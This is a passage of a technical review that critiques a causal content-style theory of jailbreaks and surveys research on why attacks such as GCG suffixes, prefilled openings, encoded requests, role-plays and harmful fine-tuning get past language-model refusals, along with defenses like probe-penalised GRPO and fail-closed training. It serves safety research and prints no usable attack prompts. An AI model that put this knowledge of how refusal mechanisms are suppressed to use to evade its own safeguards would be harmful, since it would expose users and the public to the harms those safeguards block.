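According to the theorem, a probe that minimises both terms recovers the intent up to an invertible map. If the alignment loss is zero, the probe's output is the same for any two contexts paired in training. If the pairs link all contexts, directly or through others, the output is the same in every context, so it depends only on c. The uniformity loss then keeps different intents apart, since merging two of them would reduce the spread.

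This last step is correct for a finite list of intents but incomplete for continuous ones. Suppose intent is a number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the probe doubles it and keeps only the fractional part. Intents of 0.2 and 0.7 both become 0.4, yet the outputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The original theorem by von Kügelgen and colleagues excludes such maps by requiring smooth functions, and the same requirement would complete the step here.

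Zhou and colleagues build four views of each harmful request:

| View | Text that the model has read | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The request | Yes |
| Agreeing opening | The request and a word such as "Sure" | Yes |
| Suffix | The request and an optimized string | None listed |
| Partial answer | The request and the start of a harmful answer | None listed |

The plain view forms a pair with each of the others, which links all four.

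They then freeze the probe and use it to train the language model. The model starts from one of the three attacked views and writes a group of continuations. Some carry on with the harmful answer and some turn back and refuse. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), makes continuations more likely if they score above their group's average. Each token costs

pₜ = max(0, cos(g(hₜ), z) − τ),

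where z is the probe's output for the plain request, the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and τ is a threshold, which worked best at 0.2. A harmful answer therefore loses points with every token, and a late refusal should stop the losses. A separate reward for good writing discourages the model from avoiding the penalty by writing nothing.

### Independence and connectivity

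The theorem assumes that intent and context are independent. Zhou and colleagues argue that this holds in their data because they attach agreeing openings to both harmful and harmless requests. But they list no harmless requests with suffixes.

Suppose that half of the requests are harmful and appear equally often in all four views, while the harmless ones appear equally often in two, the plain request and the agreeing opening. Harmful requests with a suffix then make up one eighth of the data. No harmless request has a suffix, so a request with one is certain to be harmful. For a plain request or one with an agreeing opening, the probability of harm falls from one half to one third.

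The original theorem requires that practically every combination of content and style can occur, which is a weaker condition than independence. Even this condition fails in the listed data, because harmless requests with suffixes never occur. The probe could treat any odd string as a sign of harmful intent and still do perfectly in training. The language model also sees suffixes only on harmful requests, so it could learn to refuse a gardening question that ends in a few stray characters. Adding suffixes to harmless requests would fix this.

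The connectivity assumption, that pairs link all contexts, holds for the four views but not for a request in cipher or one that follows two hundred invented exchanges, because neither is paired with anything in training. The alignment loss can therefore be zero whatever the probe outputs for such a request. If the trained model resists a new kind of attack anyway, the theorem doesn't explain that generalisation.

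### Whether the hidden state contains the intent

A probe can recover the intent c from the hidden state h = f(c, s) only if f(c, s) and f(c′, s′) differ whenever c and c′ do. This condition is hard to meet when s is the whole context and h is a single vector at one token.

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) offers some evidence that the last layer usually retains information about harm. Probes on the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B reached an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 99% on WildJailbreak, a collection that includes jailbreak prompts. They reached 83% and 84% on two other collections.

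But a probe may score highly without detecting intent. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that probes for malicious input learn trigger words and patterns typical of instructions. Simple methods that use only short word sequences did about as well as the probes, which performed poorly on data unlike their training data.

With suffix attacks, the condition may not hold at some token positions. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that a GCG suffix supplies most of the information reaching the last template token, so the intent may be only weakly represented there. But it must still be present somewhere in the context, because the model answers that particular request.

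The doubt is greater for requests hidden in computer code. *HARC* reports that such prompts looked much like harmless ones along both the harmfulness and the refusal direction. The harm signal returned over the first 32 tokens of the answer, but more weakly than for DAN and PAIR, which by then resembled ordinary harmful answers. A low reading along one direction doesn't mean the information is gone, and the later signal may come from the harmful answer instead of the request. Still, if any attack removes the intent from the hidden state, this one is a likely candidate.

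### A conflict between the theorem and the reward

A user who asked for stolen passwords still wants them after the model has refused. A probe that matched the theorem's description would therefore output z throughout the answer. The cosine would stay at 1, and every token would receive a penalty of 0.8 regardless of its content. A harmful answer of 100 tokens and a refusal of 100 tokens would each receive a total penalty of 80. GRPO compares only continuations within a group, so this penalty would just train the model to write shorter answers.

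Zhou and colleagues expect the penalty to fall to zero once the model refuses. If the model wrote five harmful tokens before refusing, the total penalty would be 4 instead of 80, and the model could learn from the difference. This requires the probe to respond to the answer's content.

The probe may well respond to refusals, because none of the four views contains one and the alignment loss never trains the probe to ignore them. But then the probe measures whether the text is heading towards harm rather than what the user wants, and an ordinary classifier for harmful text might do the same without any theorem about intent. Counting refusals as style doesn't help, because the reward would then fail. Counting them as content would mean the model's answer changes what the user asked for.

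### Results on prompts and prefilled answers

A training method can work even if its theory is wrong. Zhou and colleagues took harmful training requests from HEx-PHI and harmless ones from Alpaca, and tested the trained models on AdvBench:

| Attack | Llama 3.1 8B before | After | Qwen2.5 7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing opening | 51% | 0% | 26% | 0% |
| GCG suffix | 74% | 18% | 43% | 1% |
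| Encoded request (CodeChameleon) | 96% | 24% | 93% | 26% |
| Nested scenarios (ReNeLLM) | 80% | 5% | 47% | 3% |
| Story within a story (DeepInception) | 87% | 24% | 89% | 0% |
| PAIR role-plays | 29% | 17% | 37% | 16% |

Agreeing openings also fell from 27% to 0% on Llama 2 7B.

The starting rates, except those for openings, come from *Think Twice, Generate Once* (Phan, Li and Lei, 2025), which reported them for the same models. These "before" rates and the "after" rates therefore come from different groups' experiments, so differences in set-up could account for part of the change.

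The method of Phan, Li and Lei involves no extra training of the language model. After every 32 tokens, the model judges whether its text so far is harmful, and if so it goes back to an earlier point. With eight checks, GCG's success on Llama 3.1 fell from 74% to 25%, but the encoding attack's only from 96% to 71%. (Zhou and colleagues' comparison table gives 36% for the encoding attack, which is the figure for Qwen, so it makes the rival method look better than it was.)

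Eliminating the effect of prefilling doesn't require a causal theory. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B to respond to a request with a prefilled opening as they would to the same request without it. Afterwards, 50 prefilling attacks produced no increase in compliance. Training on hidden states or attention didn't work, presumably because the opening comes after the request and can't affect the model's states at the request's tokens. The successful method trained the models on what to write next, as late-refusal training does.

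Encoded requests still succeed about a quarter of the time, including on Qwen2.5 14B, where the rate fell from 75% to 25%. On that model, Phan, Li and Lei found that two separate programs that check only the prompt stopped the encoding attack completely. Such a program can recognise a suspicious format without decoding the request, so a model that ignored the format entirely would lose useful evidence. But one of these programs hardly affected GCG, and a program that reacts to a format may also block harmless encoded requests.

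PAIR's success rate fell by the smallest proportion on both models in the table, although role-play is the kind of rewording that the content-style model was meant to explain. None of the four training views rewords the request, but ReNeLLM also relies on rewording, and its success rate fell to 5% and 3%. Neither the label "style" nor the list of training views predicts this difference between the two attacks.

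The models' scores in mathematics, programming and truthfulness changed by less than four points. None of these tests measures refusals of harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more often in general. Many-shot jailbreaking is listed among the attacks tested, but the results table has no column for it. The table does include a related attack that puts examples in the prompt, and its success rate fell to 0%.

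### The fine-tuning results

Even the broad definition of style leaves out fine-tuning, but Zhou and colleagues report that their method protects Llama 2 7B Chat against it. They used three attacks from earlier work: training on 100 harmful answers, training the model to describe itself as absolutely obedient, and teaching it to comply when a trigger phrase appears. The first two columns of attack success rates below match those published by Qi and colleagues exactly, and the last comes from a separate experiment of theirs:

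| Training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Limited change to first tokens | Zhou and colleagues | Late-refusal training, then ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 88.9% | 4.6% | 1.8% | 55.2% |
| Obedient identity | 79.5% | 8.1% | 0.0% | 53.9% |
| Trigger phrase | 90.9% | 10.9% | 6.5% | 80.0% |

The third column is more impressive if the attack came after the defense. Zhou and colleagues describe testing the attacks on a model "fine-tuned via TSC-GRPO", their name for the method. This most naturally means that they trained the model to resist first and attacked it afterwards, but it could also mean that the model learned from the attack data under their reward.

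If the defense came first, the comparison with the second column is uneven. Limiting how much the first tokens can change happens during the attack and requires a company to control how its customers fine-tune, whereas a model trained in advance has to withstand whatever training the attacker chooses. The last column is a fairer comparison, because Qi and colleagues trained the model to refuse partway through an answer and then attacked it with ordinary fine-tuning, after which more than half of the harmful requests succeeded.

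The theorem would not explain a drop from 55% to 2%, because it concerns a probe that reads hidden states under fixed weights. The test requests may also have been familiar. Zhou and colleagues took their harmful training requests from HEx-PHI, and they say they followed the protocol of Qi and colleagues, which measures success on the same collection. Without a clear order and new test requests, these figures are weak evidence that training against broad style protects a model from fine-tuning.

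### Transfer between kinds of context

If the probe had learned to separate intent from context in general, a few kinds of context should have been enough to train it. Zhou and colleagues tested this by leaving out views and measuring GCG's success on Llama 2. The defense worked best with all four views and was much weaker without the suffix and partial-answer views.

So ignoring an agreeing opening doesn't fully carry over to ignoring a suffix. This fits the connectivity condition, which covers only contexts that appear in training. The experiment can't show whether invariance to wording transfers to suffixes, because none of the views is a paraphrase. A direct test would train one model on paraphrases alone and another on suffixes alone, then attack both with suffixes.

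Zhou and colleagues also removed the probe's penalty from the reward, which left the model vulnerable. This shows that the penalty helps, but not that it has to come from a causal probe. To test that, they would have needed to compare it with a penalty from an ordinary harm classifier, using the same starting texts and amount of training.

Transfer also depends on what the training holds constant. Gautam and colleagues found that training a model to keep its outputs constant under jailbreaks also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Keeping certain internal activations constant under sycophantic prompts improved resistance to jailbreaks. But when they trained Gemma to stay calm after repeated rejection, keeping outputs constant worked, while keeping internal activations constant made the problem worse. Jailbreaks, sycophantic prompts and repeated rejection all change the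 context while the task stays fixed, so they all count as style changes under the broad definition, which gives no reason to expect different results.

### What the broad definition can predict

The broad definition counts everything in an input except its intent as style, so two inputs with the same intent can differ only in style. Every input attack therefore works through style. But the same is true of inputs that fail. A GCG suffix that jailbreaks a model and a random string that doesn't both change the style, as do the list suffix that worked on Llama 2 and the poem suffix that never did. Explaining why some succeed requires something else, such as the suffix's influence on attention.

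The definition of content makes the account even harder to refute. In the theorem, content is whatever stays fixed within the training pairs. If a trained model fails against a new attack, someone defending the account can say that the pairs didn't include that style. If the attack alters what the user wants, they can say that it changed the content. Both replies may be correct, but if both are always allowed, no jailbreak could count as evidence against the account.

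The narrow definition is easier to falsify because its familiar-variation condition can fail, as it seems to for ordinary GCG suffixes. Calling these suffixes style removes the conflict but doesn't explain how they work.

Even the wider definition doesn't cover every jailbreak. Qi and colleagues tested an attack that leaves the input and weights unchanged and alters only the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks each token. The attacker tries many settings and keeps the most harmful answer. This succeeded on 54.9% of HEx-PHI requests to Llama 2 7B Chat. Late-refusal training reduced the success rate to 11.3%.

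The broad view does provide a training recipe, which is to keep the intent fixed, vary everything else, and teach the model to make the same decision. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* uses much the same recipe without a causal graph. The recipe has worked well enough to be worth using, whether or not one accepts the theorem.

To turn the recipe into an explanation, its defenders would have to commit to results before testing. They could make at least these predictions:

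- **A new family of attacks.** Train on openings and suffixes, and leave out ciphers and many-shot prompts. Success on the omitted attacks should fall further than it does when an ordinary harm classifier supplies the penalty.
- **Harmless requests in the same contexts.** Add the suffixes, openings and ciphers to harmless requests. The model should answer these as often as it answers the plain versions. If it refuses more of them, it has learned to react to the context.
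- **Which requests succeed.** Before the model answers, measure how far each attack moves the probe's output from its value for the plain request. The attacks that move it furthest should succeed most often. The results for encoded requests hint at this, but the test needs both measurements on the same model.

None of these extends to fine-tuning. The function f depends on the weights, so after fine-tuning the same intent and context produce a different hidden state. Detecting the intent with a probe would still not be enough to predict a refusal, because harm remained detectable in Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models even when they complied.

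## Explanations that span several kinds of attack

If the content-style model doesn't explain suffixes, long contexts and prefilled openings, another explanation might cover all the attacks, or each might need its own. Researchers have proposed two kinds of general explanation. Some describe what causes an attack to work, such as a conflict between two things the model learned. Others describe an effect that attacks share inside the model, such as weakening a refusal signal. Attacks with different causes can have the same effect, so identifying one doesn't settle the other.

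| Explanation | What successful attacks should share | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competing objectives | Refusing conflicts with something else the model learned to do | An attack that works without such a conflict |
| Mismatched generalization | Refusal training did not cover the input | Equally unfamiliar inputs that the model refuses |
| Shared weak point | The same refusal signal falls | An attack that works while the signal stays high |
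| Harm recognised but not acted on | The model still represents the harm | An attack that hides the harm from the model |
| Separate mechanisms | Nothing beyond the harmful answer | One repair that stops every attack |

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt proposed the first two explanations in *Jailbroken* (2023). The first is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that makes them conflict. For example, if the prompt forbids the usual phrases of refusal, the model can refuse only by disobeying an instruction. The second is mismatched generalization, in which safety training doesn't cover some inputs that the model can understand. This seems to explain why translating requests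 into rare languages works.

The competing-objectives explanation fits prefilling and many-shot prompts well. A model learns in pre-training to continue an agreeing opening or a series of similar exchanges, and refusing would break the pattern. The explanation fits GCG suffixes less well, because an unreadable string contains no obvious instruction that a refusal would disobey. Mismatched generalization doesn't account for the suffixes' success either, since Arditi and colleagues found that a model still refused requests followed by random strings.

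Neither idea predicts how well an attack will work. Nobody can measure two objectives before an attack to find out which is stronger, so any success can be explained afterwards by saying that the objective favoring the attack was stronger. Fine-tuning attacks also fit these ideas poorly, because the attacker changes what the model has learned instead of exploiting an existing conflict.

### One direction against many jailbreaks

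If attacks share a weak point, a repair derived from one should work against others. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, tested this on seven open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They combined 352 harmful requests with 26 types of jailbreak, including role-plays, requests for poems and GCG suffixes. For each type that worked, they computed a jailbreak vector:

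v = mean of [h(request with jailbreak) − h(plain request)],

where h is the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then subtracted one type's vector from the model's hidden states while it answered successful attacks of every type, including its own.

The table shows the percentage of these attacks that still succeeded after the intervention. All of them had worked before it. As a control, the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length. The last column is explained below.

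| Model | Random vector | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors without the harmfulness component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 66% | 2% | 48% |
| Vicuna 7B | 57% | 2% | 40% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 61% | 0.1% | 30% |
| MPT 7B | 71% | 5% | 7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 80% | 0% | 58% |

The vector from GCG suffixes stopped every attack tested on the Vicuna and Qwen models, although most of those attacks used readable text. The vector from requests for poems stopped at least 98% of them. An Italian translation, which did not jailbreak the models, gave a vector much less similar to the rest, so the shared direction reflects more than a change in wording.

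Some of the effect comes from disturbing the model. Random vectors alone stopped 20% to 43% of the attacks, and subtracting jailbreak vectors lowered Qwen's MMLU score by as much as 16 percentage points. Part of the nearly complete transfer on Qwen may therefore come from damage to the model. The tests didn't include many-shot prompts, prefilled answers or fine-tuned models.

To find out what the vectors had in common, Ball and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. They removed the component along this direction from each jailbreak vector and repeated the experiment. The vectors became much weaker in every model except MPT, but still did better than random ones (last column). Lowering the harmfulness signal seems to be a large part of what these attacks share, though not all of it.

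The size of the drop in the harmfulness signal was a poor predictor of an attack's success. Requests for poems lowered the signal more than most attacks did, yet succeeded only 33% of the time against Vicuna 13B. One persona prompt lowered it less in Qwen and succeeded about 96% of the time.

### Training several refusal signals

In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) try to remove the same kind of weak point. They found that six kinds of jailbreak all lowered the activity of the refusal direction, by up to 83%. They call current models "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power is cut, because losing this one signal is enough to stop them refusing. A fail-closed model would have other signals that could still produce a refusal.

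Their training method runs in rounds. In each round they find a direction that controls refusal and add it to the list of those already found. They then remove all of these directions from every hidden state h,

h′ = h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions on the list. With these directions gone, they train the model to refuse harmful requests anyway, so it has to find another way to do so. A second term in the loss keeps its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

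After up to ten rounds, the average attack success rate over five models and six attacks fell from 28% to 1.6%. Three of the attacks, including GCG, searched for new prompts against the trained models, so the defense did more than block old prompts. But the share of XSTest's harmless questions that the models answered also fell, from 92% to 80%. With latent adversarial training, which doesn't build separate refusal directions, the attack success rate was 2.1%. The difference between the two methods was not statistically significant, so low attack success alone can't confirm that redundancy is why the first method works. Models given latent adversarial training answered only 61% of the XSTest questions, however.

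Experiments on the trained Llama 3 8B give more direct evidence. Coalson and Hong added each of the ten directions separately to the hidden states for harmless requests, and three of the directions each cut compliance below 10%. When they removed all ten, the model still answered only 1% of harmful requests. In the same test, a comparison model trained with only the newest direction removed each time answered 97%.

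This shows that refusal in the first model no longer depends on those ten directions, but it doesn't show what refusal depends on instead. Five of the directions were hardly active on any prompt, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model a non-linear way to refuse.

Different attacks also lowered the first five directions by different amounts. GCG lowered each of them by 10% to 15%. PAIR and AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts) lowered the first two by 53% to 58% and the other three by 25% to 45%. A model with a single refusal signal would not show these differences, because any attack that prevents it from deciding to refuse has to lower that signal. The weak point may therefore result more from how ordinary training arranges refusal than from any similarity between the attacks.

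### Harm recognised but not acted on

A jailbreak could also leave the model's recognition of harm intact but stop that recognition from leading to refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) give evidence for this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They read harmfulness from the hidden states of the instruction and refusal from those of the template tokens after it. Some jailbreaks reduced the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgement of harm. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also hardly changed that judgement, consistent with what Cao and colleagues found after harmless fine-tuning.

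This seems to conflict with the finding that jailbreaks lower the harmfulness signal. Part of the difference may come from where researchers measured the signal. Ball and colleagues mainly measured it at the end of the prompt, which in a suffix attack comes after the request. Harm could be hard to detect there even if it is easy to detect at the request itself. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the signal dropped less in most models.

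In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) measured both places in the same prompts. They wrote a harmless counterpart for each harmful request, with the same topic, grammar and output format. They then put both versions into four role-play prompts, which set the request in a threat analysis, a military briefing, a security exercise or a historical case. Across four models, average refusal rates fell from 41–99% to about 10% or less.

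Let r be the average difference between hidden states for harmful and harmless requests without role-play, and δ the same difference with role-play. Their measure of how much of the original contrast remains is

ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖².

For example, if r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 2), ρ is 12/16 = 0.75. In the later layers of three models, for AdvBench requests that the models stopped refusing under the role-play, ρ was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens where the answer starts. When the models still refused under the role-play, ρ at the start of the answer was 0.26 to 0.30.

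The plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system message that the role-plays lacked, which could have affected these figures. Gemma 2 9B had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern, with 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the answer.

Chowdhury and colleagues then put the missing contrast back at the start of the answer. In the best settings, the model again refused every request, but this result was exploratory because they had derived the correction from the same requests. Later corrections, tested on new requests, also restored many refusals, but one of them raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The hidden states at the start of the answer influence refusal, but these corrections did not restore the models' ability to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

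In the fine-tuned models of Cao and colleagues, the harm signal was still readable at the end of the request but faded at the last template token. It faded at nearly the same place in the study where the attacker changed the prompt instead of the weights. The two studies use different measures, so we can't compare how much of the signal was lost in each.

In *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in other attacks. They first copied hidden states from a harmful prompt into a matching harmless one, such as a question about baking a cake, and recorded which states made the model refuse. Across 40 pairs, the strongest effect came from the middle layers at the tokens just after the harmful word. The effect then weakened, but partly returned at the last token.

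They trained a detector on hidden states from the whole prompt, using about 5,500 ordinary prompts and no known jailbreaks. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of XSTest's harmless questions:

| Attack on Llama 3.1 8B | Linear probe | Whole-prompt detector |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilled answer | 87.3% | 98.8% |
| GCG suffix | 64.2% | 85.4% |
| AutoDAN | 98.8% | 100% |

As expected, the early harm signal survives suffixes and prefilled openings, because text placed after a request can't change the hidden states at the request. The AutoDAN result is more informative because that method can put text before the request. Role-play and many-shot prompts can do this too, so a harm signal that survives them is also informative.

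A model can't act on harm it doesn't recognise, and Hu and colleagues warn that their detector may miss requests in Base64, which some models can't read reliably. *HARC* leaves for later work a related case in which an attack makes the model represent both the request and its own answer as harmless. A defense that reconnects recognition to refusal would not work against such attacks, because the model would not have recognised any harm.

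### Evidence for several mechanisms

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, argue against a universal jailbreak mechanism. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts by applying 35 methods to 300 harmful requests, and ran them on five open models. They trained probes on the last token of the prompt to predict which attempts would succeed. On methods seen in training, the probes' accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two.

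The probes did much worse on methods left out of training. Linear probes averaged between 41% and 64% on four models, and small neural networks between 51% and 55%. Ministral 8B was an exception, at 79% with linear probes and 74% with neural networks. According to the paper, it had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

A probe can have low accuracy on a new attack even if the attack uses the same features. Each test set seems to have contained all 300 requests for one method, regardless of how many succeeded. A probe could rank these attempts correctly but put its threshold in the wrong place. Measuring how well the probes ranked the attempts would distinguish a misplaced threshold from a difference in features.

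Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to edit hidden states. Edits guided by the neural network probe cut compliance with plain harmful requests from 21.0% to 4.8%, while edits guided by the linear probe cut it only to 15.2%. This suggests that features relevant to refusal are partly non-linear. The result isn't evidence that these features differ between attacks, because each probe was trained on all the attack methods together. Kirch and colleagues say that universal features may exist in a form their probes could not detect.

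Their results are also compatible with the transfer of jailbreak vectors. Unlike a probe, which has to predict which attempts will succeed, a vector only has to push the model back towards refusal. The same push could stop many attacks even if each had succeeded for a different reason.

Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, ask why a particular jailbreak worked. They compare the model's hidden states for a successful jailbreak with those for the plain request that the model refused. At each step, their program picks one token and one sparse-autoencoder feature in the jailbreak's hidden states and sets that feature to its value for the plain request. It chooses the change that should bring the model's first word closest to the original refusal, then recalculates before the next step.

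On Llama 3.1 8B, about six changes were enough on average, while two earlier methods usually still failed after twenty. In one case study, a prompt told Llama it was in a "Developer Mode", and two changes in layer 11 made it refuse again. One strengthened a feature that responds to harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. The prompt seems to have both hidden the harm and made the request look like ordinary programming.

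The same case shows that these interpretations are uncertain. A second explanation, from layer 3, required five changes. The last change restored refusal by strengthening a feature that usually responds to harmless questions, and Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature. They also judge refusal mainly by the first word of the answer. To show that different attacks need different explanations, researchers would have to count how often the same features recur within one family of attacks and across families.

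In their results for Llama, most of the changes in the early layers were to tokens in the user's text, but by the middle layers the changes had shifted towards the template tokens before the answer. This pattern does fit a shared endpoint, where attacks might enter the model in different ways and still end up affecting the same few tokens.

### Where attacks converge and what sets them off

The refusal score from the worked example, 4ĉ + 3s − 5, shows why one repair can stop attacks with different causes. Suppose that a suffix subtracts 3 from the score, and that fine-tuning lowers the weight on ĉ from 4 to 1. In each case the request is harmful, and it is blunt unless the attacker rewords it:

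| Attack | What changes | Score | Refusal rate | Refusal rate after adding 3 to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | s falls from 1 to 0 | −1 | 27% | 88% |
| Suffix | 3 is subtracted | −1 | 27% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning | The weight on ĉ falls to 1 | −1 | 27% | 88% |

A researcher who measured the suffix's effect on the score and reversed it would stop all three attacks equally well. It would be a mistake to conclude that they have the same cause. In the first row, style is the whole cause, and the content-style model describes it correctly. (In the original model, adding 3 would also raise refusals of blunt harmless requests from 12% to 73%, which is why such repairs need testing on harmless requests.)

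The jailbreak vectors are consistent with this. Rewriting a request as a poem changes its style, while adding a GCG suffix mostly doesn't, but a vector derived from either attack stops the other. The success of a single vector against both therefore doesn't count against style as the cause when an attacker rewords a request, nor does it support style as the cause of suffix attacks.

Even the parts of one prompt can work through different components of the model. Chowdhury and colleagues separated their role-plays into a persona, a scenario and instructions on how to respond. In Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those recorded without the scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points. For the response instructions, the most effective replacement was in the layer 10 step that processes each token separately, which lowered compliance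 by 33 points. They made all these replacements at the template tokens before the answer.

Prefilling is an exception to this convergence. The prefilled opening comes after the template tokens and can't alter their hidden states, so any refusal signal there is as strong as it would be without the attack. Suppression of the refusal signal before the answer starts therefore can't explain prefilling, though the signal may weaken later in the answer.

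Researchers could test the causes by trying the fix for one kind of attack on another. Rewriting the prompt in neutral wording should stop an attack that works through tone, but not a suffix attack. The rewrite would have to keep the suffix, since removing it along with the tone would remove both causes at once. Blocking attention from the template tokens to the suffix should stop only the suffix attack. A correction at the template tokens should work against both.
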